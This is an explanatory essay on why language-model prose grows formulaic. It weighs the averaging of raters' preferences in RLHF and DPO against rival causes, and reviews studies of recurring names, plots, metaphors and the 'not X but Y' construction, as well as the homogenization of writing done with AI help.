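# Formulaic AI prose and the averaging of raters' preferences

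## How raters' choices train a language model, and the claim about its prose

Formulaic AI prose is fluent text in which a language model repeats the same names, images, plots and phrases. Critics were describing it by 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and many readers now call it "slop". A common explanation is the way the models are trained. Developers show many people pairs of answers, ask them to decide quickly which is better, combine their verdicts into one score, and train the model to score high. According to this explanation, the model's prose then drifts toward what nobody strongly dislikes.

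In March 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted what became a well-known example, a story by an unreleased model that he described as good at creative writing. The prompt asked for a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief. The narrator, a language model, mentions constraints "humming like a server farm at midnight", makes up a woman named Mila and admits that she never existed. It also tells the reader that people collect their griefs "like stones in your pockets". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the text in *They Took MY Job?*.

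Justis Mills, who once ran a flash-fiction review, had already tried R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a reputation for creative writing. One of its stories began with a woman's shadow coiled under the kitchen table, another with a jar of laughter that shattered and pooled on the floor like amber. In *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, Mills wrote that he would have been happy enough to see the shadow story in an undergraduate workshop. But he complained that grief is the most basic theme in flash fiction and a shadow the most basic metaphor for grief, and that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both took the most obvious option at every level, from the plot down to individual words. A critic in the Los Angeles Review of Books similarly wrote, in *Literature Is Not a Vibe*, that the OpenAI story reduced the human condition to "abstracted loneliness and confusion".

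Gwern Branwen, an essayist who has long written about language models, thought Mills was unfair. He replied that nobody writes from a bare prompt with no examples and no revision, and that the five human stories he had pasted into his own prompt were also mostly about death and grief. The theme alone is therefore weak evidence. Mills's better evidence is that a handful of the AI stories, read side by side, felt alike to him "to a superhuman degree".

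### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Every assistant of this kind starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next word (or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open models Tülu and OLMo, gives an example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (*RLHF Book*). Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and what sort of year 2009 was. Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops.

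Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step in that conversion. The developer collects prompts with good answers and continues the next-word training on them, so that the model learns to imitate the answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other language models.

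A rater, either a person or a model standing in for one, then sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Some forms offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert, developers reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. The winning answer isn't necessarily good, because the rater only had to prefer it to the other one.

A reward model turns these wins and losses into a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer that gives one number, r, for any answer. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s:

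P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all the pairs.

The formula has no term for the individual rater. It gives each answer one score and treats disagreement as noise around that score. If six raters in ten pick A, its best-fitting lead over the other answer is ln(6/4), about 0.4. The lead is the same whether six people love A and four can't stand it, or all ten hesitate, each only slightly more likely to pick A. Pooling means fitting one score to the choices of many raters as if they were one person.

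Some pipelines remove disagreement even earlier. The one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has three annotators compare each pair and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one vote is 67%, so only unanimous pairs are kept. If one annotator loves a story but the other two prefer the alternative, the pipeline discards that comparison, and the story's score depends on how it resembles texts that everyone agreed about.

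In the last step of the classic recipe the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the high scorers. The score is only an approximation to what raters want, and optimizing it too hard yields text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore add a charge for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty. The quantity to maximize becomes

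average r − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and β sets the price of moving. For a given prompt the exact optimum has a simple form: the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Take two stories that were equally likely at the start, one of which scores a single point higher. With β = 1 the model would end up writing it 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000 to one. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, but a small β permits strong optimization, and strong optimization can turn a slight preference into something close to a rule.

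This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model. It scores an answer as β times the logarithm of (new probability ÷ starting probability), puts that score into the Bradley-Terry formula, and trains the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. DPO still gives each answer one score, so it pools raters just as a reward model does. Both methods are forms of preference tuning.

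Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no rater. A program checks whether a sum is right or code runs, and marks the answer "correct" or "incorrect". Stories have no correct answer to check against, as *StoryAlign* (2026) points out, so whatever a model learns about fiction after SFT has to come from somebody's judgment or as a side effect of training on something else. The side effects could be large. In the R1 recipe that the *RLHF Book* describes, most of the reinforcement learning used problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on some 800,000 filtered samples, and used reward models fitted to preferences only in a final mixed stage. If raters are to blame for formulaic prose like the jar of laughter, their preferences shaped only a fairly small part of the training.

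### Model judges

The judgments used as "human feedback" now often come from language models. Lambert describes a typical contract for human comparisons as lasting six weeks, and a smaller one as costing about half a million dollars. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that a language model acting as judge costs about a tenth as much per comparison and agrees with people 85 to 90% of the time. Many teams use no human data, and the balance between human and model judgments behind the newest commercial models is not public.

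Model judges have biases of their own, a risk that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists alongside their low cost. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports a test in which language models preferred their own writing to the work of Nobel Prize winners. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested whether models whose own prose becomes more predictable also come to favor predictable prose as judges. It followed two open families of 7-billion-parameter models from the base model through SFT and DPO. The models' stories became more predictable, but their judgments of which of two stories was better hardly changed. Their preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point, with an upper bound of about five. Training also made their judgments depend more on a story's length and on the order in which the two stories appeared.

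Using a single model as the judge complicates the claim about raters, because one judge has no crowd of differing tastes to average unless it absorbed an average from its own training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses model judges to train story-writing models, gives an example. Its reference judge is a 32-billion-parameter model fitted to preferences that the researchers derived from votes on Reddit stories, so it still indirectly reflects the tastes of many voters.

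### Four kinds of sameness

People who call AI prose "samey" may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

A reader can find cliché in a single story, but similarity across one model's outputs shows only when many are compared. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* gives this as the reason the problem persists, since each output looks polished on its own. Different models' outputs can also resemble each other. Mills found a resemblance between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's fiction, and *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno, reports that lighthouses recur in the stories of four current models. Similarity also appears across the essays and stories that different people write with a model's help. Homogenization is growing similarity across many texts, regardless of who or what wrote them.

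Cliché, repetition by one model, similarity between models and similarity among their users can occur separately. A model that gave every customer the same spare, original story would be repetitive without using a single cliché, and an anthology of bad human verse may be full of clichés even though its thirty authors sound nothing alike. Two models could each repeat themselves but differ from each other, if one kept writing about lighthouses and the other about railway stations. People who use the same repetitive model may still write differently if they rewrite its output, while a model with varied output could make its users' writing more alike if they all ask it to correct the same "faults". The word "slop" doesn't distinguish between these problems. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) observes that readers sometimes find slop in text that no AI wrote, and that plenty of AI text doesn't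 strike them as slop.

Pooling raters' preferences might explain why a given text is inoffensive, but it does not by itself explain the other three patterns. Repetition also requires strong optimization, because a score only ranks stories and does not make a model write the top one every time. Resemblance between models further requires that different companies' raters, or their data, be similar. What happens to users' texts also depends on the users.

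### Who makes the claim, and in what form

Lambert argues in *Why AI writing is mid*, an Interconnects essay, that "aggregate preferences suppress quirks". He writes that companies tune their models on many metrics for the average user, although users probably disagree about what good writing is. He attributes the problem to how companies train models and whom they sell them to. He lists four other causes. Style competes with helpfulness, honesty and everything else that training rewards. Good writing takes longer to read, and the people who produce the training data are often paid a fixed sum per item, so they lose money on rich, complicated answers. Length and flattery are easier signals to pick up than quality. Developers also train models to be neutral on sensitive subjects, while the best writing tends to express an opinion.

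Gwern puts far more weight on pooling. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, from 2023, he blamed the tuning of chatbots, rather than the underlying models, for prose that bounces "relentlessly" from statement to antithesis. He noted that his GPT-3 fiction samples from June 2020 still read well by comparison. Later, in a forum discussion, someone proposed fixing the problem by hiring professional editors and literary scouts as raters. Gwern answered that prose tuned to suit everyone may suit no one. A panel of experts still pools different people's preferences, and the only panel that avoids this problem consists of the current user alone. He also wanted to know how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between people. He had asked a developer of a major image generator and a senior person at a language-model company, and neither knew.

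*The Information Theory Behind Why AI Writing Sucks*, a popular version of the argument, uses a numerical example. One rater gives an idiosyncratic passage 5 out of 5 and another gives it 2, while everybody gives a sterile passage 4, so the sterile passage is the safe choice for the optimizer. That is true of these numbers, since 5 and 2 average 3.5. But if the second rater had given the idiosyncratic passage a 4, it would have won with 4.5. Averaging doesn't penalize variance itself, so the argument holds only if quirky prose loses more points from the people who dislike it than it gains from the people who love it.

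Scott Alexander's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a different account. He builds on the blogger Nostalgebraist, who borrowed Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that immediately impresses the reader. Alexander suggests that raters with minimal training reward sentences that sound literary for the half second before one notices that they mean nothing, and that a model of limited capacity then learns a few dozen impressive words ("echo", "whisper", "heartbeat") and a template that joins a concrete object to an abstraction. He compares this to Kenya's primary-school leaving exam, in which pupils have forty minutes to impress an examiner and come prepared with lists of "wow words". *HW 02 Slop Readers* (2026), on the blog Putanumonit, similarly describes graders who check whether a paragraph sounds literary instead of asking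 whether they would still be thinking about it a month later. The post adds that language models now do the grading.

Averaging the preferences of raters who disagree should favor tidy, hedged and flat prose, while hasty rating should favor showy prose. The jar of laughter is showy, and readers who dislike it are easy to find, so the stories that made AI fiction notorious fit Alexander's account, which rests on haste, better than Gwern's, which rests on averaging. Alexander's account doesn't require raters to disagree, because a gimmick works on nearly everyone for half a second. But he is guessing when he says that raters' verdicts shaped both models. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its story writer, and R1's published training method uses preferences only late and in a limited role.

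### The parts of the claim, and its rivals

The full claim joins these arguments and has four parts, any of which could fail while the others hold.

The claim that averaging raters' preferences makes AI prose formulaic assumes that raters' choices between two pieces of prose reflect stable differences in taste, and not just inattention or random choice. If all raters wanted the same thing, pooling their choices would lose nothing.

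Their choices are pooled. This is the best-established part, since the usual formula does it by construction.

Raters judge answers quickly. Payment per item suggests this, and so does a known bias, mentioned by Lambert, that gives the opening of an answer a disproportionate effect on the choice. Neither fact shows how a rater would have chosen after reading slowly.

Optimization is strong. If β were large or the training run short, the model would keep most of its original variety, even with a crude score.

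There are at least five other ways to arrive at the same prose:

- All raters may share a taste for familiar, predictable text when quality is equal (typicality bias), in which case one rater would have the same effect as a thousand.
- The optimizer may be enough by itself, by concentrating probability on outputs that were already likely or that score only slightly higher (sharpening).
- Models may pick up the manner by imitation, from example answers that other assistants wrote or from the ChatGPT text that now fills the web, which Gwern thinks has affected even models without preference tuning.
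- The patterns may come from pretraining, because human fiction is itself full of grief, shadows and things that will not stay buried.
- Readers may simply have seen too much of it, so that a device which works well the first time grates by the fiftieth.

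## Stock names, plots and phrases in AI writing

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Sil Hamilton and David Mimno sent four language models five short requests, including "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", a thousand times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse". More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

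Hamilton and Mimno also had another model extract the first names, settings and professions from every story. They kept the words that at least two of the four models used, then ended the list where further words covered few additional stories. This left eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, and one setting, the lighthouse. At least one of the eleven appears in 88.3% of the stories, and adding the next fifty words raises the figure to 98%.

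The abstract reports "little difference between models", which is true of the lighthouse setting but not of the characters' names. The lighthouse recurs in all four models' stories, though it is nearly seven times as frequent in Claude's as in GPT's. Most of the names are common in only one model's stories. Gemini's hero is Elias, a name that occurs 10,752 times per million words in its stories and 9 times per million in Claude's. Mara is mainly a GPT name, and Elara an OLMo name.

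The prompts were bare, so Gwern's complaint about Mills applies here too, since few people who want a good story would use a three-word prompt. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behavior with more complex prompts and larger models, but they give no figures for either.

These frequencies are far higher than in human fiction. The table gives occurrences per million words in the AI stories, in 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021, and in the fiction in OLMo 3's training data.

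| Word | AI stories | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Amateur fiction doesn't explain the stock names and settings either. Among 272,600 stories from Reddit's writing-prompts forum, 235 have a lighthouse and three have a character named Elara. The models did not get these names from human fiction, though it may well be full of grief and shadows, as one rival explanation holds.

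### The search through OLMo 3's training data

Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source because OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the model's training data. A classifier found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, though in a test about a quarter of what it labeled fiction was something else. Most of the stories came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They included a lot of fan fiction about anime, video games and cartoons, as well as toilet humor and adult content. Only 3,053 of the stories, just under 4%, contained any of the eleven core words.

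The share differs by stage. It is 3.0% of the 68,674 stories in the SFT data, 8.0% of the 6,876 in the DPO data, and 10.9% of the 3,408 in the data for reinforcement learning. (The counts by stage add up to 3,010, a small discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.)

A model that just copied its post-training stories would use a core word about one time in 25. OLMo writes "lighthouse" almost 200 times as often as it appears in the fiction used after pretraining, so something amplified a small subset of the data. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because the WildChat users often asked for particular characters, whereas "Write a story" leaves everything open. Hamilton and Mimno did not separate out the training stories that answer bare requests, which would allow a fairer comparison.

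Preference tuning could account for the rest even if raters only slightly favored stories with a core word. Suppose a model starts out using a core word in 3.8% of its stories, and those stories receive a reward half a point higher than the others. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they would win 62% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, the exact optimum multiplies the odds that a story uses a core word by exp(5), about 148, which raises the share to 85%. The half point is hypothetical, as Hamilton and Mimno did not measure rewards.

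The paper does not show that the rise from 3.0% to 10.9% came from raters choosing Elias over the alternatives. Where the data held a chosen and a rejected answer, the count covers only the chosen one. If the rejected stories had lighthouses just as often, the model learned nothing about lighthouses from the choices. The stages also draw on different collections, with different prompts and different models writing the answers, so the share could rise from one stage to the next even if raters had no preference.

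It is also unclear whether people made the choices. In UltraFeedback, a public preference set and one of the sources with many core words, 13.8% of 341 stories contain one. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) report in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that GPT-4 judged UltraFeedback, GPT-4o judged the preference data for Tülu 3, and human raters judged the HelpSteer sets. Hamilton and Mimno do not report who or what judged the largest DPO source, which has 4,990 stories. Among the larger sources, "IF_multi_constraints" has the highest share of stories with a core word, at 20.4% of 1,650. It looks like a set of exercises in following several instructions at once, which has little to do with taste in fiction.

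Hamilton and Mimno offer a different guess, which they leave for later work. Developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill much of the fiction in the post-training data. Once a model avoids both, an uncopyrighted character like an elderly lighthouse keeper is among the safest choices left. If that is right, the sameness comes from a rule that every company applies, and the raters' tastes matter little.

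### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests that real users had typed into a chatbot, not limited to fiction. Each model answered each request 50 times. The paper compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point the same way. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

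Some of the overlap is word for word. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models returned identical mottos for a self-help page, which is less surprising because both come from Alibaba. The best-known example comes from asking models for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the answers, Jiang and colleagues saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

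Two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, whoever writes them, so they are naturally more similar than answers to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, under a sampling method that is supposed to increase variety. That share is roughly two to three times as high, but the excess is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale and don't claim that they are a matched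 baseline.

The finding that models often compare time to a river holds up despite the criticism. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, without using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 older answers that Jiang's team had collected. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the older answers, so the weaving cluster more or less disappears and the river looks even more common than before. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer's team tried.

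Neither team has human answers to compare with. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, and a few hundred of them might well choose the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and did not use the pilot as a baseline.

*Artificial Hivemind* also has more direct evidence on pooling. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 people's ratings of each item and found that reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed, even when overall quality was comparable. One would expect this weakness in a score that treats disagreement as noise. But the finding concerns how models judge answers, and doesn't show that pooling ratings leads models to write about the river. Jiang and colleagues say they don't know why different models converge, and suggest shared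 data or training on text from other models as possible causes.

### Recurring plots

Franz Kafka's "Give It Up" is a one-paragraph story in which a man asks a policeman the way and the policeman tells him to give it up. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), GPT-4 continued the story 100 times from its first part. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 versions and the second right in 18. A bakery serves as a landmark in 16. The policeman's repeated helpfulness is a larger repetition than the bakery, but counting words would reveal only the bakery.

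In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied plots on a much larger scale. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a prompt that could have led to each, and gave the prompts to five current models. Including the human originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging almost 5,000 words. A language model then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the narrator comments on the theme.

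The AI narrators explained the theme in 77% of stories and the human ones in 52%. The AI stories had no subplots in 79% of cases, compared with 57% for the human ones. The models conveyed emotion through bodily sensations, such as a tightening chest or cold sweat, in 81% of their stories, compared with 38% for people, who were much more likely to write simply that a character felt afraid. Human authors also named real books and writers about twice as often. Using only the answers about plot and structure, and none about style, a classifier distinguished AI from human stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2 out of 100 (a measure that balances misses against false alarms).

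These habits remain after clichés are edited out, so cliché and sameness of plot are separate problems. When Russell's team had Gemini remove clichés and purple prose from 278 of its own stories, the classifier's score on them fell only from 95.5 to 93.9.

The results in *StoryScope* are also evidence against the idea that models write the average human story. If they did, their stories should sit in the middle of the human ones, with less spread. Model stories are less spread out, with human stories lying on average 22% farther from their own center, but the human and model centers differ. Even the model closest to the human authors is farther from them than any two models are from each other.

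This counts against the idea that "average" means average human writing, but less against Gwern's argument, because the story that raters object to least need not resemble the stories people write. The method also enlarges the gap, because the 304 questions came from using a model to look for differences between the human and AI versions of 100 stories set aside for that purpose, and because authors with stories in published anthologies are hardly representative of human writers.

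### Is it just typical prose?

A language model picks likely words, and raters may prefer familiar text (typicality bias), so AI prose might simply be the most typical prose there is. At the level of words and grammar, that is wrong for current models. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected conversations, coding sessions and school essays from nine frontier or near-frontier models, along with some output from five smaller open ones. They counted features that psychologists of language associate with slow or difficult reading:

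- pairs of neighboring words that never occur in a large reference corpus
- stacked nouns, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- nouns pressed into service as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- lifeless subjects with verbs that suit living ones, as in a conversation that "is eating its own tail"

All nine models used more rare word sequences and more lifeless subjects of this kind than human writers did. The comparison for rare sequences was narrow, because the human writers were American schoolchildren with high essay scores. Clark and colleagues also compared every sentence with a paraphrase, made by translating it into Japanese and back. Almost all the frontier models' originals had more rare word pairs than the paraphrases. But machine translation tends toward common wording, so this comparison probably overstates how unusual the originals were. The study measured only the texts and did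 not time any readers.

The effects were small in the Llama models and grew within the OLMo family from the base model to the instruction-following one to the reasoning one. Clark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the cause. It can reward a correct answer even if nobody can follow the working, and a limit on length rewards saying more in fewer words. To see whether pressure to be brief can change grammar, they trained a small Qwen model to turn data records into sentences and penalized it for length. Without a KL penalty, any length penalty made the model settle on the shorter of two correct variants, for instance by always dropping an optional "that", which people keep or drop depending on the context. The preference for shorter variants spread to similar constructions that the model had not practiced, but to only one of four unrelated ones.

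The mechanism works in a toy setting, but it is unknown whether it operated in any commercial model. Human raters would be an unlikely cause here, because they tend to prefer longer answers. The trend is also not uniform, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on these measures.

Phrasing that is rare in human writing can be common in a model's, so a model can use rare phrasing and still repeat stock elements such as lighthouses. The name "Elara" is almost absent from human fiction, but OLMo writes it constantly. One of Clark's examples, a remark about software tests "verified red against the original", contains a word pair that is missing from the reference corpus but that Claude Opus 5 used four times in a single conversation. Typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, could hardly lead human raters to favor a name they almost never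 see in fiction. It might lead a model rater to favor one if that model had been trained on enough stories by other models.

### "Not X but Y"

Readers may complain most about the figure of speech that denies one thing in order to assert another, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The example comes from *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), named after the Greek term for correcting oneself for effect. Boggia counted the figure in texts by three Claude models and by human writers in the same genres. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and the humans 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it less often than the humans, 1.3 times compared with 8.2. The rates hardly differed in journalism and encyclopedia articles.

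If this pattern is real, a general taste for the figure among raters can't fully explain it, since that taste should have raised the rate everywhere. But the evidence is thin. Boggia had about twenty passages of model text per genre, ran seven tests, and concedes that neither result would survive a strict correction for running that many. The human speakers included Jefferson and Lincoln. The detector may also miscount. An Italian version was right 82% of the time on model text but only 17% on human text, where it mistook many ordinary uses of "but" for the figure. If the English version errs in the same direction, it inflates the human rates, and the models' apparently lower rate in informal answers is partly an artifact.

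The overuse is clearer in Mandarin. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, examined 5,285 answers from five commercial models and found the equivalent construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as in human texts, although the human rate rests on only 38 occurrences. They also checked whether the context gave anyone a reason to think X and whether rejecting X added anything. By that standard, 52.8% of the models' uses were correct but unnecessary, compared with a third of the human ones. Outright errors were rare, at 1.3%.

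Peng and colleagues then tested how evaluators respond to the figure by rewriting "not X, but Y" as "Y, not X" and giving both versions to five reward models. Three of the five preferred the original in 68 to 77% of the decided comparisons, even where the contrast was unnecessary. A fourth slightly preferred the original, and the fifth preferred the rewrite. One commentary said that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was not because he had finally won but because of twenty years' work. A model judge described the sentence as "slightly odd logically" but still chose it, because it "reads smoothly and passionately". The judge's choice resembles that of Scott Alexander's half-second reader.

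Zamaraeva and colleagues studied a similar phrase, "rather than", which is about seven times as frequent in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models used it in every paper they wrote from a real title and abstract, while GPT-4o used it no more than human authors did in 2019. In the two human-judged HelpSteer sets, answers containing "rather than" had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning, after allowing for length. The advantage was 9% when GPT-4o was the judge, and there was none when GPT-4 was.

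That is the best evidence so far that human raters favor a stock phrase, but it is modest. Answers containing "rather than" may be better in other ways, such as being more careful, and the raters may have been rewarding that instead. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the damage comes from judging answers in pairs. One disclaimer looks honest, and a rater who sees only two answers at a time can't object to the eighth disclaimer in a paper or the thousandth in a field. This could happen with one rater as easily as with many, so their conjecture doesn't depend on pooling raters' preferences.

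### Tiring of a familiar voice

A reader who commented on Lambert's essay at Interconnects argued that if the best human writer were cloned a billion times, "they'd very quickly stop being the best writer", because everyone would get tired of their quirks. The commenter had loved the way Gemini 2.5 Pro explained things, but after a week grew tired of "imagine a football field". On this view, a developer can't solve the problem by finding a better voice, since readers will tire of any distinctive one and the alternative is a bland one.

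Overexposure explains some things that the other accounts explain poorly. Mills could accept the shadow story as one student's work but disliked it as one of a batch. Overexposure would also explain why raters can prefer a phrase in comparisons that later irritates the public, even if the phrase hasn't changed and the raters weren't careless.

Part of this is arithmetic, since even a reader whose tastes never change will be annoyed more often as a phrase spreads. Two of the researchers on the "rather than" study labeled uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate without knowing where they came from. One was annoyed by 11.5% of the 2026 uses and the other by 8.3%, and they seldom picked the same ones. If each use has a chance p of annoying a reader, a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 11.5%, that probability is 11.5% for a paper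 with one use and 52% for a paper with six, the median for 2026.

It is less certain whether irritation grows with exposure. One of the two annotators felt that it did. That annotator's rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat from the first items to the last but was higher in a later session, so Zamaraeva and colleagues leave the question open.

Overexposure cannot explain why AI stories repeat the same names and settings. The name Elias is 900 times as common in the AI stories as in novels, whether or not readers are tired of it, and models from four developers all write about lighthouses. Overexposure also doesn't explain why some constructions are hard to read the first time.

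Some readers like repetition. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites Reddit users who describe AI-generated fiction as "addicting", and psychological research on the pleasure of rewatching a film or revisiting a museum. Whether readers asked for the repetition may explain why it pleases some and annoys others. A person who asks a chatbot for the same scenario every evening, with a slightly different ending each time, wants the repetition, while someone who finds a character named Elara in three unrelated stories didn't ask for it.

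## What happens to stories and essays written with AI help

Most people who write with a model take an idea from it, let it finish a paragraph or have it tidy a draft, rather than publish its output unchanged. Their own additions might restore the variety that the model's writing lacks. To test this, researchers have had people write on the same topics with and without a model.

Most later work builds on an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in Britain, not selected for writing skill, to write a story of exactly eight sentences about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. The writers couldn't change the prompt or paste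 the ideas into their stories. Nearly nine in ten writers with access to GPT-4 asked for at least one idea.

Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing at first who had received help. Ratings for novelty were 5.4% higher with one idea and 8.1% higher with up to five. Ratings for usefulness, meaning suitability for young readers and the chance of becoming a published book, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher. Raters also found the five-idea group's stories better written and less boring, but no funnier.

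The gain went mostly to the less creative writers. Before starting, everyone took a quick creativity test that asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. Access to five ideas raised low scorers' ratings for novelty by 10.7% and for writing quality by up to 26.6%, which put them level with the high scorers. The high scorers' ratings hardly changed.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average of all the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised a story's similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. The aided stories were also more than four points closer to GPT-4's ideas, so the writers had stayed near what they were given.

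### Why a single text doesn't show it

Suppose a large number of people write sea stories, and their stories are spread evenly over twenty plots. Two stories picked at random share a plot 5% of the time. Then everyone gets a model that suggests a ghost ship, a plot nobody had thought of. Forty percent of the writers take the suggestion, and the rest spread evenly over the original twenty plots, so each of those plots gets 3% of the stories. The chance that two random stories share a plot is now 0.4² + 20 × 0.03², or about 18%.

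Suppose 40% of writers take an AI's suggestion to write about a ghost ship, and raters give those stories 6 points and all others 5. The average rating rises from 5 to 5.4, but matching plots become more than three times as common. Each writer who took the suggestion got an idea that was new to them. A rater who reads only one ghost-ship story has no reason to mark it down, and a rater who reads two stories will find that both are about ghost ships only 16% of the time.

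Similarity is measured between pairs of texts, and 10,000 stories make about 50 million pairs. Raters and reward models can't judge how similar an answer is to what the language model wrote for other users, because they score it without seeing those answers.

Writers in the experiment who had access to GPT-4 rated their own stories no more novel or useful than writers without access rated theirs. They missed the gain as well as the loss of variety, which only shows up when the whole set is measured. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes work by Moon, Green and Kushlev, who measured how much essays contribute to the variety of a collection and found that human essays contribute roughly two to eight times as much as GPT-4's.

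Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the model, but if everyone uses it, the range of stories narrows. They suggest this could become a downward spiral, because writers who find that readers prefer their assisted work will use the model more.

The experiment establishes both halves of that argument, but it doesn't show that the loss of variety outweighs the gain. It didn't measure how much variety is worth, and raters found the average assisted story more novel. Someone who reads three stories a year might well be better off with assisted ones, while an editor with five hundred submissions might not. The spiral also depends on writers learning from editors or sales figures that assisted stories do better, since writers couldn't tell by themselves.

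### Shared advice and tuned advice

People who get the same advice will produce similar work whether or not the advice comes from a machine. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) gives the example of a tip to put a mirror opposite a window. Each room arranged this way gets brighter, and the rooms start to look alike.

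*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer that pooled 19 studies and found significant homogenization. The effect was strongest when people had to come up with ideas for a defined problem. De Rooij and Biskjaer liken it to fixation, the long-known tendency of people to stay close to an example they have seen. On this account, AI models increase the scale of the effect because so many people see similar examples at the same time.

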